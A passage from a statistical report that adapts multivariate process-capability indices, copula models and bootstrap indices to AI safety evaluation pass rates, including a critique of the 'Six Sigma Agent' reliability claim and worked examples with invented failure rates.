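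Foster and colleagues point out that the definition also works without a normal distribution. The permitted region may be an ellipsoid, a box or some other shape. The drawback is that R depends on the whole joint distribution, including its extreme tail. Chen considers the sampling theory difficult and suggests resampling and simulation instead.

Tang and Barnett wanted something easier to compute. They construct a rectangle that is guaranteed to contain at least 1 − δ of the units, then compare its edges with the limits. They describe three ways to build the rectangle, all of which lead to an index of the form

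$$C = \min_i \frac{d_i}{k\,\sigma_i + |\mu_i - T_i|}$$

where $T_i$ is the target, midway between the limits, and k is the number of standard deviations from the mean to the edge of the rectangle. Only k differs between the methods.

| Method | k for v measurements | k for v = 2, δ = 0.27% |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the process ellipsoid | $\sqrt{\chi^2_{v,1-\delta}}$ | 3.44 |
| Bonferroni | $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta/2v)$ | 3.2 |
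| Šidák | $\Phi^{-1}\left(\tfrac12[1+(1-\delta)^{1/v}]\right)$ | 3.2 |

The Bonferroni method divides the tolerated failures equally among all the limits, because the share of units that fail at least one requirement cannot exceed the sum of the shares that fail each one. The Šidák method uses a theorem that if measurements are jointly normal and all have symmetrical two-sided limits, the chance that all of them conform is at least the product of their separate chances.

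None of these formulas contains the correlation, and the guarantee holds at any correlation, so the tester does not have to estimate it. In the example, the Bonferroni and Šidák indices are both 0.62, and the projection index is 0.58, whether ρ is 0 or 0.95. The projection rectangle becomes wider relative to the other two as requirements are added. With ten measurements, it is 42% to 53% wider for the failure shares that Tang and Barnett tabulate. The Šidák rectangle is always slightly narrower than the Bonferroni one, but the difference is negligible at low failure rates. The Bonferroni method assumes less, since it requires only that each measurement is normal, not that they are all jointly normal.

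All three indices are conservative, which is preferable for a safety claim. A value of 1 or more means that few enough units fail, provided the data are roughly normal, but a value slightly below 1 does not prove that too many fail.

Tang and Barnett also combine Bonferroni with Chebyshev's inequality to get a version that assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution. Chebyshev's inequality is that at most 1/k² of any distribution lies k or more standard deviations from its mean. For two measurements and δ of 0.27%, k is √(2/0.0027), or about 27. Few real processes have limits 27 standard deviations away, so this version would reject nearly every process.

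### Principal components

Some indices try to remove the correlation before combining anything. Principal component analysis replaces the original measurements with uncorrelated combinations of them, ordered from the one that varies most to the one that varies least. Wang and Chen (1998), in *Capability index using principal components analysis*, applied it to capability. As González and Sánchez describe the method, the analyst projects the data and the limits onto each component, computes an ordinary index for each one, and takes the geometric mean:

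$$C^{PC} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} C_{PC_i}\right)^{1/m}$$

where m is the number of components. In the running example at a correlation of 0.95, the two components are proportional to the sum and the difference of the measurements. Their standard deviations are 1.40 and 0.22, and the limits, once projected, lie 2.83 from the centre on both. The indices are 0.68 and 4.22, with a geometric mean of 1.69. This is even more misleading than the volume ratio, since 5.9% of units fail. The two measurements almost never differ by much, and the excellent index for their difference offsets the poor one for their sum.

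Another problem is that projecting the limits enlarges the permitted region, as González and Sánchez note. In the example, the new region is a tilted square with twice the area of the original. A unit with measurements of 2.8 and 0 exceeds the limit of 2 on the first measurement, but it lies 1.98 from the centre on both components, well within the projected limits.

González and Sánchez's main objection to the equal weights is that the first components matter more than the last. In 2005, Wang therefore proposed a weighted geometric mean, with weights based on each component's variance. This helps in the running example, where weights proportional to variance lower the index to 0.71. But a system may still fail on a component with little variance.

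Suppose a tester runs two safety evaluations under many configurations. The pass rate for refusing to help with crimes has a mean 12 points above its limit and a standard deviation of 4 points. The pass rate for staying within permissions has a mean 0.5 points above its limit and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The two pass rates are uncorrelated and normally distributed. The refusal index is 12/(3 × 4), or 1.0. The permissions index is 0.5/(3 × 0.5), or 0.33, and 16% of configurations fall below the permissions limit.

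The first principal component is the refusal rate, which accounts for 98.5% of the variance. An analyst who kept only that component would report an index of 1.0, while the variance-weighted mean of both components would be 0.98. Analysts can easily keep only the first component, because the R package *mpci* lets users choose how many to include.

Rescaling every pass rate to the same standard deviation would not fully solve the problem. If three evaluations have correlations of 0.9 with each other and a fourth is uncorrelated with them, the first component accounts for 70% of the variance and gives the fourth no weight. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which results vary most, and these need not be related to the limits.

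### The ISO standard

The international standard *Statistical methods in process management* (2013), part 6 of ISO's series on capability, distinguishes Type I indices, which are based on a probability, from Type II indices, which are based on a ratio of areas or volumes. It leaves the choice between them to the user's preference.

One of its Type I indices begins with the same permitted ellipsoid as Taam's. The user finds the largest contour of the process distribution that fits inside it, calculates the probability P that a unit falls within that contour, and converts P to an index:

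$$C_p = \frac13\,\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{P+1}{2}\right)$$

The Type II index is normally the v-th root of the volume ratio, which reduces it to one dimension. The volume ratio of 1.08 in the example therefore becomes 1.04. The Type I index for the same data is 0.31, down from 0.50 at zero correlation, because the longer ellipse must shrink further to fit inside the circle. The process is thus acceptable under the Type II index but not under the Type I index, although both come from the same standard. As the correlation increases, fewer units fail, yet the Type I index falls and the Type II index rises more than it should.

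| Index | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume ratio (Taam) | 0.34 | 1.08 |
| ISO Type I | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Area component of the capability vector | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Bonferroni or Šidák | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Chen | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| Principal components, unweighted | not determined | 1.69 |
| *Actual any-failure rate* | *8.9%* | *5.9%* |

(With equal variances and no correlation, every direction is equally a principal component.)

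ISO's worked example shows that the choice can also matter on real data. It uses the positions of 100 drilled holes, each required to be within 0.25 mm of a target. An index that ignores the location of the mean comes to 2.43, while two that account for it come to 1.48 and 1.81. If the last two are read as normal-theory indices, they imply failure rates that differ by a factor of more than 100.

The standard also describes a more flexible approach, in which a quality function q converts all the measurements of a unit into one score. The function might equal 1 at the target and 0.5 at the boundary of the permitted region. The index then compares percentiles of the scores:

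$$C_{pk} = \frac{q_{50\%} - q_{\text{bound}}}{q_{50\%} - q_{0.135\%}}$$

Here $q_{50\%}$ is the median and $q_{0.135\%}$ is the value that only 0.135% of units fall below. This approach suits limits that depend on one another. In ISO's example, a slot that is wider than its minimum is allowed to be further out of position, because the matching part will still fit. A safety requirement could take a similar form. For example, a tester might accept a lower refusal rate if whatever got through was less harmful.

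### Do pass rates meet the assumptions?

The indices assume **joint normality**, but a single pass-or-fail result is far from normal because it can only be 1 or 0. If its mean is p, its variance must be p(1 − p). The spread therefore adds no information to the pass rate, and an index that divides a margin by the spread only restates the pass rate in another form.

When the true pass rate is near 100%, the distribution of batch pass rates is lopsided. Take a true pass rate of 0.99 and batches of 100 independent trials. The standard deviation of the batch pass rate is almost exactly one percentage point, so a fitted normal curve would put about 16% of batches above 100%, which is impossible. In fact, 37% of batches score exactly 100%. Rescaling the scores cannot make them normally distributed, because those batches would still all have the same value. The normal curve also underestimates how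 many batches fall below the lower limit. With a limit of 0.96, the ordinary index is 1.0, which would mean that 0.13% of batches fall below the limit if pass rates were normally distributed. The binomial distribution gives 0.34%. Larger batches would improve the approximation, but they would also shrink the standard deviation and so raise the index without any change in the model.

**Capability indices assume a stable process.** ISO reserves "capability" for processes that control charts have shown to be in statistical control. Otherwise the same calculation yields only a "performance" index, as it does even for the drilled holes, whose positions were out of control. The standard adds that separating special from common causes is usually harder with several measurements than with one. Running a tester's chosen configurations once before release gives no evidence of stability over time, so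 almost any index for an AI system would be a performance index under ISO's definitions. ISO also assumes that someone has already shown the measuring system to be adequate, which for AI evaluations would mean checking the judge.

The formulas assume **a known covariance matrix**, Σ, but testers have only an estimate. Pearn and colleagues derive how this affects the volume ratio. With two measurements and n units, the estimated ratio is too high on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − 3), or about 1.09 for 25 units. With ten measurements, their general formula gives a factor of about 4.5 for 25 units and still 1.28 for 125 units, the minimum that ISO prefers. Taking the v-th root makes the error much smaller, and a tester can divide by the factor to correct the average, but both calculations still assume normal data.

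Estimates of the share of good units can also be too low. Foster and colleagues simulated the printing of small squares on capacitors, with eight position errors per part and samples of 100 parts. In one case, 92% of parts were good, but the usual calculation from an estimated mean and covariance matrix gave an average of 69%. When they expressed the eight errors in terms of known independent causes, such as rotation or stretching, they recovered the 92%. Some of the original gap probably came from simulated measurement noise, which affected the estimates but not the true figure. The method also requires knowing the causes in advance. Engineers may know them for a printing press, but nobody has an equally complete list for a language model.

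When the estimates are uncertain, the conclusion also depends on whether a test starts by assuming that the process is capable. Tang and Barnett assume that it is. With 25 units, two measurements and a tolerated failure share of 1%, their test rejects that assumption at the 5% level only if the estimated index is below 0.74. Pearn and colleagues assume that the process is not capable. By their formula, an estimated volume ratio from 25 units has to exceed about 1.53 before one can conclude that the true ratio is above 1. The two tests concern different indices, but the second assumption is clearly more appropriate for a safety claim.

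The volume ratio and the T² test in the capability vector both require more units than measurements. Without them, the estimated process ellipsoid is flat, so its volume is zero and the volume ratio is infinite, and the T² formula can't be used. A tester with 12 evaluations and 10 configurations would have this problem. Tang and Barnett describe work by Boyles that avoids it by imposing a structure on the covariance matrix, but he designed it for the same characteristic measured at many points on a regular grid, and different safety evaluations have no such grid. The Bonferroni and Šidák indices avoid the problem because they need only the separate means and standard deviations.

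The indices assume two-sided limits, but pass rates have only a lower limit. Treating 100% as the upper limit makes the ellipsoid methods give badly wrong results. If the lower limit is 90%, the target is the midpoint, 95%, and Taam's second index would penalise a model that averages 99% for being four points above it. Making 100% the target doesn't work either, because no ellipsoid centred on the edge of a box fits inside the box. Tang and Barnett regard one-sided limits as a straightforward extension of their rectangles. This is clearly true for Bonferroni, because the tolerated failures are divided among v limits instead of 2v, which lowers k for two measurements from 3.2 to 3.0.

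### What could be used on pass rates

A one-sided form of Chen's index is the most promising candidate for pass rates over many configurations. It replaces the distance from the midpoint in the original definition with the failure rate, and the distance to the limit with the highest failure rate allowed. For each configuration, the index then uses the largest ratio of failure rate to allowed rate across the evaluations.

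Suppose the refusal test requires a pass rate of 0.90 and the permissions test 0.98. The allowances are 10 points and 2 points.

| Configuration | Refusal | Permissions | Share of allowance used | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.97 | 0.990 | 0.30 and 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.996 | 0.70 and 0.20 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.96 | 0.984 | 0.40 and 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D | 0.99 | 0.978 | 0.10 and 1.10 | 1.10 |

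R is the value that the largest share does not exceed in the required proportion of configurations, and the index is 1/R. If the largest share is at most 0.80 of the allowance in 95% of configurations, the index at that level is 1.25. High scores on one evaluation cannot compensate for a failure on another, as configuration D shows. The calculation does not assume a normal distribution or require a covariance matrix, because the rows already contain the correlation. It also works for graded scores, such as a judge's rating of how harmful an answer is, as long as they have a best possible value and a limit.

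However, the tester has to choose the required proportion. 120 configurations are too few for the industrial standard of 99.73%, because on average only a third of one configuration would lie beyond that point. An index at the 95% level is feasible, but it isn't comparable with an industrial threshold such as 1.33. The pass rates in each row are also estimates, so the index still depends on how many trials produced them.

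ISO's quality function leads to a closely related index. Write w for the largest share of the allowance used and let q = 1 − w/2, which is 1 for a perfect configuration and 0.5 at the limit. The ISO formula then becomes

$$C_{pk} = \frac{1 - w_{50\%}}{w_{\text{high}} - w_{50\%}}$$

where $w_{\text{high}}$ is the chosen upper percentile. With a median of 0.4 and an upper percentile of 0.8, this gives 1.5 instead of 1.25. Both forms reach 1 at exactly the same point, when the upper percentile equals the full allowance, but they disagree about how much better than that a system is. A tester who reports such an index has to say which form it is.

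When separate suites have no matching rows, the one-sided Bonferroni method can still be used. Tang and Barnett suggest replacing its normal quantiles with quantiles of the actual distribution. For ten evaluations and a tolerated failure share of 5%, each evaluation would have to meet its limit in at least 99.5% of configurations. The guarantee then holds regardless of how the failures overlap, but the requirement may be far too strict if they usually occur in the same configurations. Estimating such a high percentile reliably again takes at least several hundred configurations.

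The volume ratios and the principal-component indices are unsuitable because they can exceed 1 while a known requirement fails often, and the ratio in Kakde and colleagues' index can never fall below 1. Even Chen's form cannot be applied to single episodes, where each requirement yields only a pass or a fail. The tester can only convert the share of failing episodes to the index scale, as Wierda did for manufactured parts in 1992.

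## Can the share of cases that fail any test serve as the index?

A tester who has results for individual episodes can count the failures directly. The all-failure rate, the share of episodes that fail every requirement, is useful alongside the any-failure rate. Computing either rate requires no covariance matrix or assumption of a normal distribution, but it does require a pass-or-fail result on every requirement for every episode.

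Which rate matters more depends on how harm occurs. If one failure is enough to cause harm, as when an agent leaks a customer's data, the any-failure rate matters more. The all-failure rate of the safeguards is more relevant when harm occurs only if a model writes malicious code, a filter misses it and a reviewer approves it.

### A running example

In this example, whose figures are all invented, an office agent must protect private data, keep to its permissions and report accurately what it has done. 95% of the test episodes are ordinary, and 5% are hard, perhaps because a document the agent reads contains planted instructions. Within each kind of episode, failures on the three requirements are independent of one another.

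| Episodes | Share | Private data | Permissions | Accurate reports | Any failure | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 1% | 1.69% | 0.00001% |
| Hard | 5% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 66.4% | 2.4% |
| All | 100% | 1.19% | 1.975% | 2.95% | 4.93% | 0.12% |

A hard episode passes all three requirements with probability 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6, or 33.6%, so 66.4% of hard episodes fail at least one. Only one episode in twenty is hard, but hard episodes account for two-thirds of the any-failure rate and nearly all of the all-failure rate. Both rates would therefore change if hard episodes became more common.

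Now suppose the tester had run three separate suites on the same mix of episodes and knew only the single failure rates $f_1$, $f_2$ and $f_3$. The any-failure rate would still have to lie between two bounds, whatever the correlation:

$$\max_i f_i \;\le\; f_{\text{any}} \;\le\; \min\Big(1,\ \sum_i f_i\Big)$$

In the example, the any-failure rate must be between 2.95% and 6.12%. It would be 2.95% if every leak and every breach of permissions occurred in an episode that also had an inaccurate report, and 6.12% if no episode had more than one failure. The all-failure rate can't exceed the smallest single rate, 1.19%, and could be zero when failures are this rare.

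The bounds move apart as the suite grows. With ten evaluations that each have a 2% failure rate, the any-failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 20%.

### Turning the rate into an index

Wierda's conversion, which Foster and colleagues use for their capacitors, is the one-sided formula for a single measurement, with the any-failure rate in place of the single failure rate:

$$C = \tfrac13\,\Phi^{-1}(1 - f_{\text{any}})$$

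For the office agent, $\Phi^{-1}(0.9507)$ is 1.65, so the index is 0.55. Individually, the three requirements have indices of 0.75, 0.69 and 0.63. If the tester knew only the bounds, the index could be anything from 0.52 to 0.63.

Saha and Maiti describe three other ways to turn the same rate into an index. Borges and Ho divide the failure rate by two before converting it, as if half the failures lay beyond each of two limits. Maiti and colleagues' generalised index is the share of units that conform divided by the share that should. Yeh and Bhattacharya divide the tolerated failure rate by the actual one. The table applies all four indices to the running example, using the industrial standard of 99.73% conforming where an index needs a standard.

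| Index | Formula | Running example | With half the failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wierda | $\tfrac13\Phi^{-1}(1-f)$ | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Borges and Ho | $\tfrac13\Phi^{-1}(1-f/2)$ | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Generalised | $(1-f)/0.9973$ | 0.953 | 0.978 |
| Yeh and Bhattacharya | $0.0027/f$ | 0.05 | 0.11 |

Wierda's version fits pass rates better than Borges and Ho's because a pass rate has only a lower limit. The generalised index is easy to misread. The office agent scores 0.953, which looks close to the required 1, but it fails 18 times as often as the standard allows. An agent that never failed would score only 1.003. If the tester required 95% conformance instead of 99.73%, the office agent would pass with 1.001.

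All four are the any-failure rate in another form, so they rank any two systems in the same order. Foster and colleagues remark that the share of good units is a useful index by itself. For most readers of a safety report, "about 5% of episodes had at least one failure" is clearer than 0.55. The converted figure mainly helps in comparisons with industrial thresholds, and people who see it should also see the rate.

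### What goes wrong if the tester assumes independence

A tester who has only the single failure rates may be tempted to assume that failures are independent across all episodes. The two rates would then be

$$f_{\text{any}} = 1 - \prod_i (1 - f_i), \qquad f_{\text{all}} = \prod_i f_i$$

For the office agent, the first formula gives 6.00% and the true figure is 4.93%, an error that is not very large and is on the safe side. The second formula gives about 7 episodes per million, but the true figure is 1,200 per million, which is 173 times as many. The second error is this large even though most people would call the correlations weak, at 0.18 between leaks and breaches of permissions and 0.20 and 0.23 for the other two pairs.

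When failures tend to occur in the same episodes, fewer episodes have any failure and more have several than if failures were independent. Assuming independence therefore overstates the any-failure rate and understates the all-failure rate. This holds whenever some episodes are harder than others on every requirement. Both errors can reverse if failures tend to occur in different episodes, as when a cautious agent rarely leaks data but often refuses harmless work.

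The correlations between each pair of tests do not fully determine the share of cases that fail at least one. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Josef Chen, 2026) gives a small example with three failures that each occur in half of cases. In one version, a quarter of cases have no failure and the rest have exactly two. In the other, three-quarters of cases have exactly one failure and a quarter have all three. Every pair is uncorrelated in both versions, but the any-failure rate is 75% in the first and 100% in the second, and the all-failure rate is zero in the first and 25% in the second.

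When failures are rarer, pairwise data bound the any-failure rate much more tightly, relative to its size, than the all-failure rate. In the running example, 0.30% of episodes fail the first two requirements, 0.40% the first and third, and 0.60% the second and third. These figures put the any-failure rate between 4.81% and 5.11%, but the all-failure rate could still be anything from zero to 0.30%. The only sure way to learn the all-failure rate is to count the episodes that fail all three requirements.

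### Filling the gap with a Gaussian copula

Counting takes a lot of episodes when joint failures are rare, so statisticians often model them instead. A copula is a rule for joining several separate distributions into one joint distribution. The Gaussian copula, the most familiar kind, works as follows for passes and fails:

1. Give each episode an invisible score on each requirement. The scores on each requirement follow a normal distribution.
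2. Set a cut-off for each requirement so that the right share of scores falls below it. Those are the failures.
3. Correlate the invisible scores just enough that each pair of requirements fails together as often as in the data.
4. Work out how often all the scores fall below their cut-offs at once.

The simplest version builds every score from one shared part U and one private part. If U is the easiness of the episode, τ the cut-off and ρ the correlation between scores, the probability of failing a given requirement in an episode with U = u is

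$$p(u) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\tau - \sqrt{\rho}\,u}{\sqrt{1-\rho}}\right)$$

Once u is fixed, the failures are independent, so an episode fails all m requirements with probability $p(u)^m$. Averaging over u gives the all-failure rate.

The invisible scores are much more strongly correlated than the passes and fails they produce. For the office agent, the correlations between scores have to be 0.58 to 0.61 to reproduce pass-or-fail correlations of 0.18 to 0.23. A numerical calculation with these values gives an any-failure rate of 4.97%, very close to the true 4.93%, and an all-failure rate of about 0.17%, some 40% above the true 0.12%. The copula is far better than assuming independence, but its estimate of joint failure still depends on a guess about the shape of the data.

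### Sixty-seven models and the same mathematics problem

In June 2026, Josef Chen published a test of this kind of guess. The failures were different models' wrong answers to mathematics problems, so the study doesn't directly measure one model's failures on several safety requirements. But the mathematics is the same, with models in place of requirements.

The study used 67 models from 21 providers. No model got the right answer on 17 (5.2%) of the 330 problems that all 67 had attempted. A Gaussian copula fitted to every pair of models predicted 2.3% (seven or eight problems), and a simpler version with one shared factor predicted 2.1%. Josef Chen also tried a Clayton copula, which allows more clustering among extreme failures, and it predicted 2.6%.

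Josef Chen attributes the gap to a small share of problems that defeat every model, whatever its usual accuracy. Write π for that share and α for the chance that a given model fails any other problem. The all-failure rate for m models is then

$$f_{\text{all}} = \pi + (1-\pi)\,\alpha^m$$

which never falls below π. Under a Gaussian copula, by contrast, it falls towards zero as models are added, because there is always some chance that one of them will succeed. The data fit this account. For random pairs of models the observed rate matched the one-part copula's prediction, and the ratio rose steadily to about 2.5 for all 67. For a suite of three or four safety evaluations, then, a copula may do reasonably well. A suite of several dozen is more worrying.

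The 5.2% rests on only 17 events, and its 95% interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%. Wrong answer keys could also explain at least part of the gap, because any model that solves a problem with a wrong key is marked wrong. If eight of the 17 problems had wrong keys, the remaining rate would be 2.7%, close to the predictions. A smaller test on programming problems is better protected against this, because Josef Chen kept only problems whose known correct solution passed the grader. All 18 models failed the same 5 of those 63 problems, or 7.9%, which was 1.7 times the full copula's prediction, though five events is a very small sample.

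The test's format seems to greatly affect how often all models fail together. On 130 multiple-choice science questions, at least one of 52 models always answered correctly, presumably because one usually guesses right. When Josef Chen removed the answer options, 18 models all failed 10 of 79 questions. Some of the increase may be because fewer models had to fail. The grading is also uncertain, because a panel of five language models judged the free answers by majority vote. The all-failure rate would have been 24% if all five judges had to accept an answer, and 4% if only one did. Even so, a multiple-choice safety test probably underestimates how often all models would fail together in open-ended work.

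An earlier version of the analysis mistakenly gave the copula the correlation between pass/fail results (0.53 on average) instead of the correlation between the latent scores behind them (0.78). The predicted all-failure rate was therefore only 0.16%, which made the real rate look 32 times too high. A safety tester who made the same mistake would badly underestimate the rate of joint failure.

### The claim of 3.4 defects per million

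*The Six Sigma Agent*, which sets itself the industrial target of 3.4 defects per million, shows how much can depend on an assumption of independence. The system splits a job into small steps, has several agents carry out each step, and takes the most common answer. If each of n agents is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability

$$P = \sum_{j > n/2} \frac{n!}{j!\,(n-j)!}\; p^{j}\,(1-p)^{n-j}$$

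where j is the number of wrong agents and n is odd. With p at 5%, a majority of five agents would be wrong in 0.116% of steps. The paper reports 3.4 defects per million with up to 13 agents, in each of three business uses, and compares this with 50,000 per million for a single agent.

These defect rates appear to be calculated, not measured. The paper's appendix derives them from the binomial formula, and the paper reports no count of defects observed or steps tested. For 13 agents, the formula gives about 1.0 defects per million, not 3.4. The 3.4 figure is the target, and 13 is the smallest odd number of agents that meets it.

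The system also starts with five agents and adds more only when no answer has 60% of the votes. It therefore adds none if at least three of the five are right and the software recognises their answers as the same. If each agent independently erred 5% of the time, extra agents should be needed in at most about 0.1% of steps. The paper reports 11%. Some of the difference could come from correct answers that the software failed to group together, but 11% is hard to reconcile with the assumed error rate and independence. Under the same rule, three agents who share a wrong answer would end the vote at once.

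The paper does discuss correlated errors. It puts the correlation between agents at 0.42 for repeated runs of one model, 0.18 when the temperature (the randomness of the output) varies, and 0.08 when the agents come from different model families. It then models a correlation of ρ by supposing that, in a share ρ of steps, all the agents are right or wrong together. The error rate becomes

$$(1-\rho)P + \rho p$$

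At a correlation of 0.08, the expression above gives about 4,000 defects per million. On Wierda's scale, the index drops from 1.5 at the target of 3.4 defects per million to 0.88. The paper nevertheless concludes that the design can tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but the formula it uses seems to have a term the wrong way round. Solving the expression above for the target, with 13 agents, gives a tolerable correlation of about 0.00005.

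The figure can exceed 4,000, although the paper presents that as an upper limit. Other patterns of error with the same correlation give very different results. The figures below are calculated from the paper's 5% error rate and do not appear in the paper.

| How the errors coincide | Correlation | Wrong majorities per million |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, 13 agents | 0 | 1 |
| Gaussian copula, unlimited agents | 0.08 | about 600 |
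| All together in 8% of steps, 13 agents | 0.08 | 4,000 |
| Worst case, 13 agents | 0.08 | 23,400 |

The copula row uses a result from *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026), which proves that under such a copula, the error rate of a majority vote can't fall below a minimum, however many models vote. That minimum is $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p)/\sqrt{\rho})$, where ρ is the correlation between latent scores, here 0.26. In the worst case, exactly seven agents fail together in 2.3% of steps and exactly one fails in 49%. Even with a correlation as low as 0.08, the error rate can therefore be thousands of times the target.

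Whether 0.08 is realistic is another matter. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten language models used as judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found 0.39 in a panel of nine. The usual formula for the equivalent number of independent votes is

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

for k judges, which gives 3.5 votes for the first panel and 2.2 for the second. Judging is a different job from processing invoices, so the correlations may not carry over exactly. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the most accurate judges, including judges from different providers.

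The equivalent number of votes measures how noisy the panel's average is, not how often the whole panel fails. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. On about half of those items, the judges wrongly chose the label "contradiction", so the failures had a recognisable common cause.

The Six Sigma Agent has another defence, since wrong agents may give different wrong answers and so fail to form a majority. The paper assumes that the chance that several errors are identical is at most one divided by the number of possible wrong answers. For a step with only two possible answers, such as whether to allow or block an action, that limit is 1 and offers no protection. With more options, the assumption can still be badly wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that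 models that missed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one model was right on 98.4%.

The Six Sigma paper concedes that voting can't correct errors that all the agents share. Voting may well remove many random errors, but supporting a claimed error rate of 3.4 per million would require directly counting how often the majority is wrong over a very large number of steps.

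### Trivial and grave failures

The most serious objection to an any-failure rate is that it counts a slightly inaccurate report the same as a leaked medical file. A developer could raise the index by making a system more dangerous. Suppose an update to the office agent eliminates inaccurate reports in ordinary episodes but increases the share that leak private data from 0.2% to 0.7%. The any-failure rate falls from 4.93% to 4.46% and the index rises from 0.55 to 0.57, even though the overall leak rate rises by 40%, from 1.19% to 1.67%.

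Weighting each failure by its severity would help, but small improvements could then offset a severe deterioration, as in any average. Reporting severe failures separately avoids this. If the tester classes all leaks and permission breaches as severe, the share of episodes with any severe failure rises from 2.86% to 3.34% after the update. Classifying each failure individually would be better still, because leaking an office address is less serious than leaking a medical file. The tester would have to define the classes before the test and check that the judge applies them consistently.

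The other remedy is to set a separate tolerated failure rate for each requirement. Yeh and Bhattacharya proposed a second index, also in Saha and Maiti's review, for a measurement whose two limits differ in importance. It divides the tolerated failure rate at each limit by the actual rate and takes the smaller result. The same calculation works for separate requirements. Suppose the tester tolerates leaks in 1% of episodes, breaches of permissions in 2% and inaccurate reports in 5%. The ratios before the update are 0.84, 1.01 and 1.69, so the index is the smallest, 0.84. The update lowers the index to 0.60, and more accurate reports cannot offset that drop.

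Separate limits don't account for how failures combine, but the tester can also set a limit for joint failures. An episode in which the agent leaks data, exceeds its permissions and then misreports what it did may be much worse than three separate lapses, because the false report hides the other two. If the tester tolerated this in only 0.05% of episodes, the ratio would be 0.05/0.12, or 0.42. That is lower than any of the other ratios, before or after the update, so joint failures would determine the index.

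## How much testing does an index need, and does it measure safety or sample size?

The office agent's failure rates were exact only because the example is invented. A real tester has to estimate such rates from a limited number of episodes, and anyone reading the index needs to know how uncertain the estimate is. Albertini and colleagues build this uncertainty into the index itself. Their method has four steps:

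1. The people who need the system set a lower limit on some measure of correctness.
2. The testers draw a stratified sample, in which each type of case appears about as often as in real use.
3. A bootstrap draws 1,000 new samples of the same size from the test results, allowing repeats, and averages each one. The middle 95% of the averages form a confidence interval.
4. The index divides the margin over the limit by the distance from the mean to the lower end of the interval:

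$$C = \frac{\text{mean} - \text{limit}}{\text{mean} - \text{lower end of interval}}$$

Albertini and colleagues call a system unacceptable if its index is below 1 and excellent if its index is above 2. They tried the method on two systems that companies already use, the card-fraud system and the cargo-space system, which works from photographs of oil platforms.

| | Deck space | Card fraud |
|---|---|---|
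| Correct results | 35 of 42 images | 8,951 of 9,033 frauds |
| Success rate | 83.3% | 99.1% |
| Lower limit | 70% | 98% |
| Published 95% interval | 71.4% to 92.9% | 98.55% to 99.67% |
| Published index | 1.12 | 1.98 |

They then interviewed four AI practitioners, two of whom had led these projects. All four strongly agreed with using bootstrapping, and three strongly agreed with the index. The fourth asked what the index adds when the mean is so far from the limit that the decision is obvious. Two practitioners thought the method handles only one metric at a time, and one suggested first merging all the metrics into a single measure, which would bring back the problems of averaging. Albertini and colleagues reply that a tester can compute an index for each metric and treat the lowest as critical.

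### Why the index grows with the sample

In a factory, σ describes how much the shafts differ from one another. Measuring more shafts gives a better estimate of σ but does not make it smaller. A confidence interval, on the other hand, narrows towards nothing as the sample grows. For a pass rate p from n independent trials and a limit L, the new index is approximately

$$C \approx \frac{(p-L)\sqrt{n}}{1.96\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

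so four times as many trials double it. The table applies this formula to the deck-space system, supposing that its success rate stayed at 83.3% in samples of other sizes.

| Images | Correct | Index |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 10 | 0.63 |
| 42 | 35 | 1.18 |
| 420 | 350 | 3.7 |
| 4,200 | 3,500 | 11.8 |

The same system goes from unacceptable to excellent without any change in its behaviour. The index equals 1 when the lower end of the interval equals the limit, so it is a significance test on a different scale. It measures the strength of the evidence that the mean is above the limit. This is useful, but a developer can raise the index simply by running more trials. Albertini and colleagues attribute the deck-space system's thin margin to the model's instability, but any system with the same success rate would have about as wide an interval after only 42 independent images.

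For fraud, 8,951 successes out of 9,033 should give an interval of about 0.2 percentage points either side of the mean, which would make the index about 5.6, not 1.98. The published interval would fit a sample of roughly 1,100 frauds, so the bootstrap may have used only part of the data.

The deck-space result also depends on how one calculates the interval. Bootstrapped intervals tend to be too narrow when the sample is small. An exact binomial interval for 35 out of 42 starts at 68.6%, below the limit, and reduces the index to 0.91. The system would then be unacceptable by the method's cut-off.

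Taking the lowest of several indices makes this problem worse. Suppose the limit is 90% on two safety evaluations, and a model passes 95% of 200 trials on one and 93% of 5,000 trials on the other. The indices are 1.7 and 4.2, so the lowest index comes from the evaluation with the higher pass rate, because it had fewer trials.

### Keeping only real variation in the denominator

One remedy is to run the suite under many configurations and separate two sources of spread in the pass rates. The true pass rate may differ between configurations, for example because the model handles one language worse than another. The observed pass rates also differ by chance, which reflects the limited number of trials per configuration rather than the system itself.

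The beta-binomial model, a common random-effects model for passes and fails, assumes that the true pass rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, with mean μ and standard deviation τ. With n trials per configuration, the variance of the observed pass rates is

$$s^2 = \tau^2 + \frac{\mu(1-\mu) - \tau^2}{n}$$

The second term is sampling noise, which disappears as n grows. Solving for τ gives

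$$\tau^2 = \frac{n s^2 - \mu(1-\mu)}{n-1}, \qquad C = \frac{\mu - L}{3\tau}$$

In an invented example, 40 configurations have a mean pass rate of 0.96 with a true standard deviation of two percentage points, and the limit is 0.90. The table shows roughly what a tester would find with different numbers of trials.

| Trials per configuration | Observed standard deviation | Albertini and colleagues' index, all trials pooled | Index from observed spread | Index from τ |
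|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.8 points | 4.4 | 0.42 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 2.8 points | 9.9 | 0.72 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 points | 31 | 0.96 | 1.0 |

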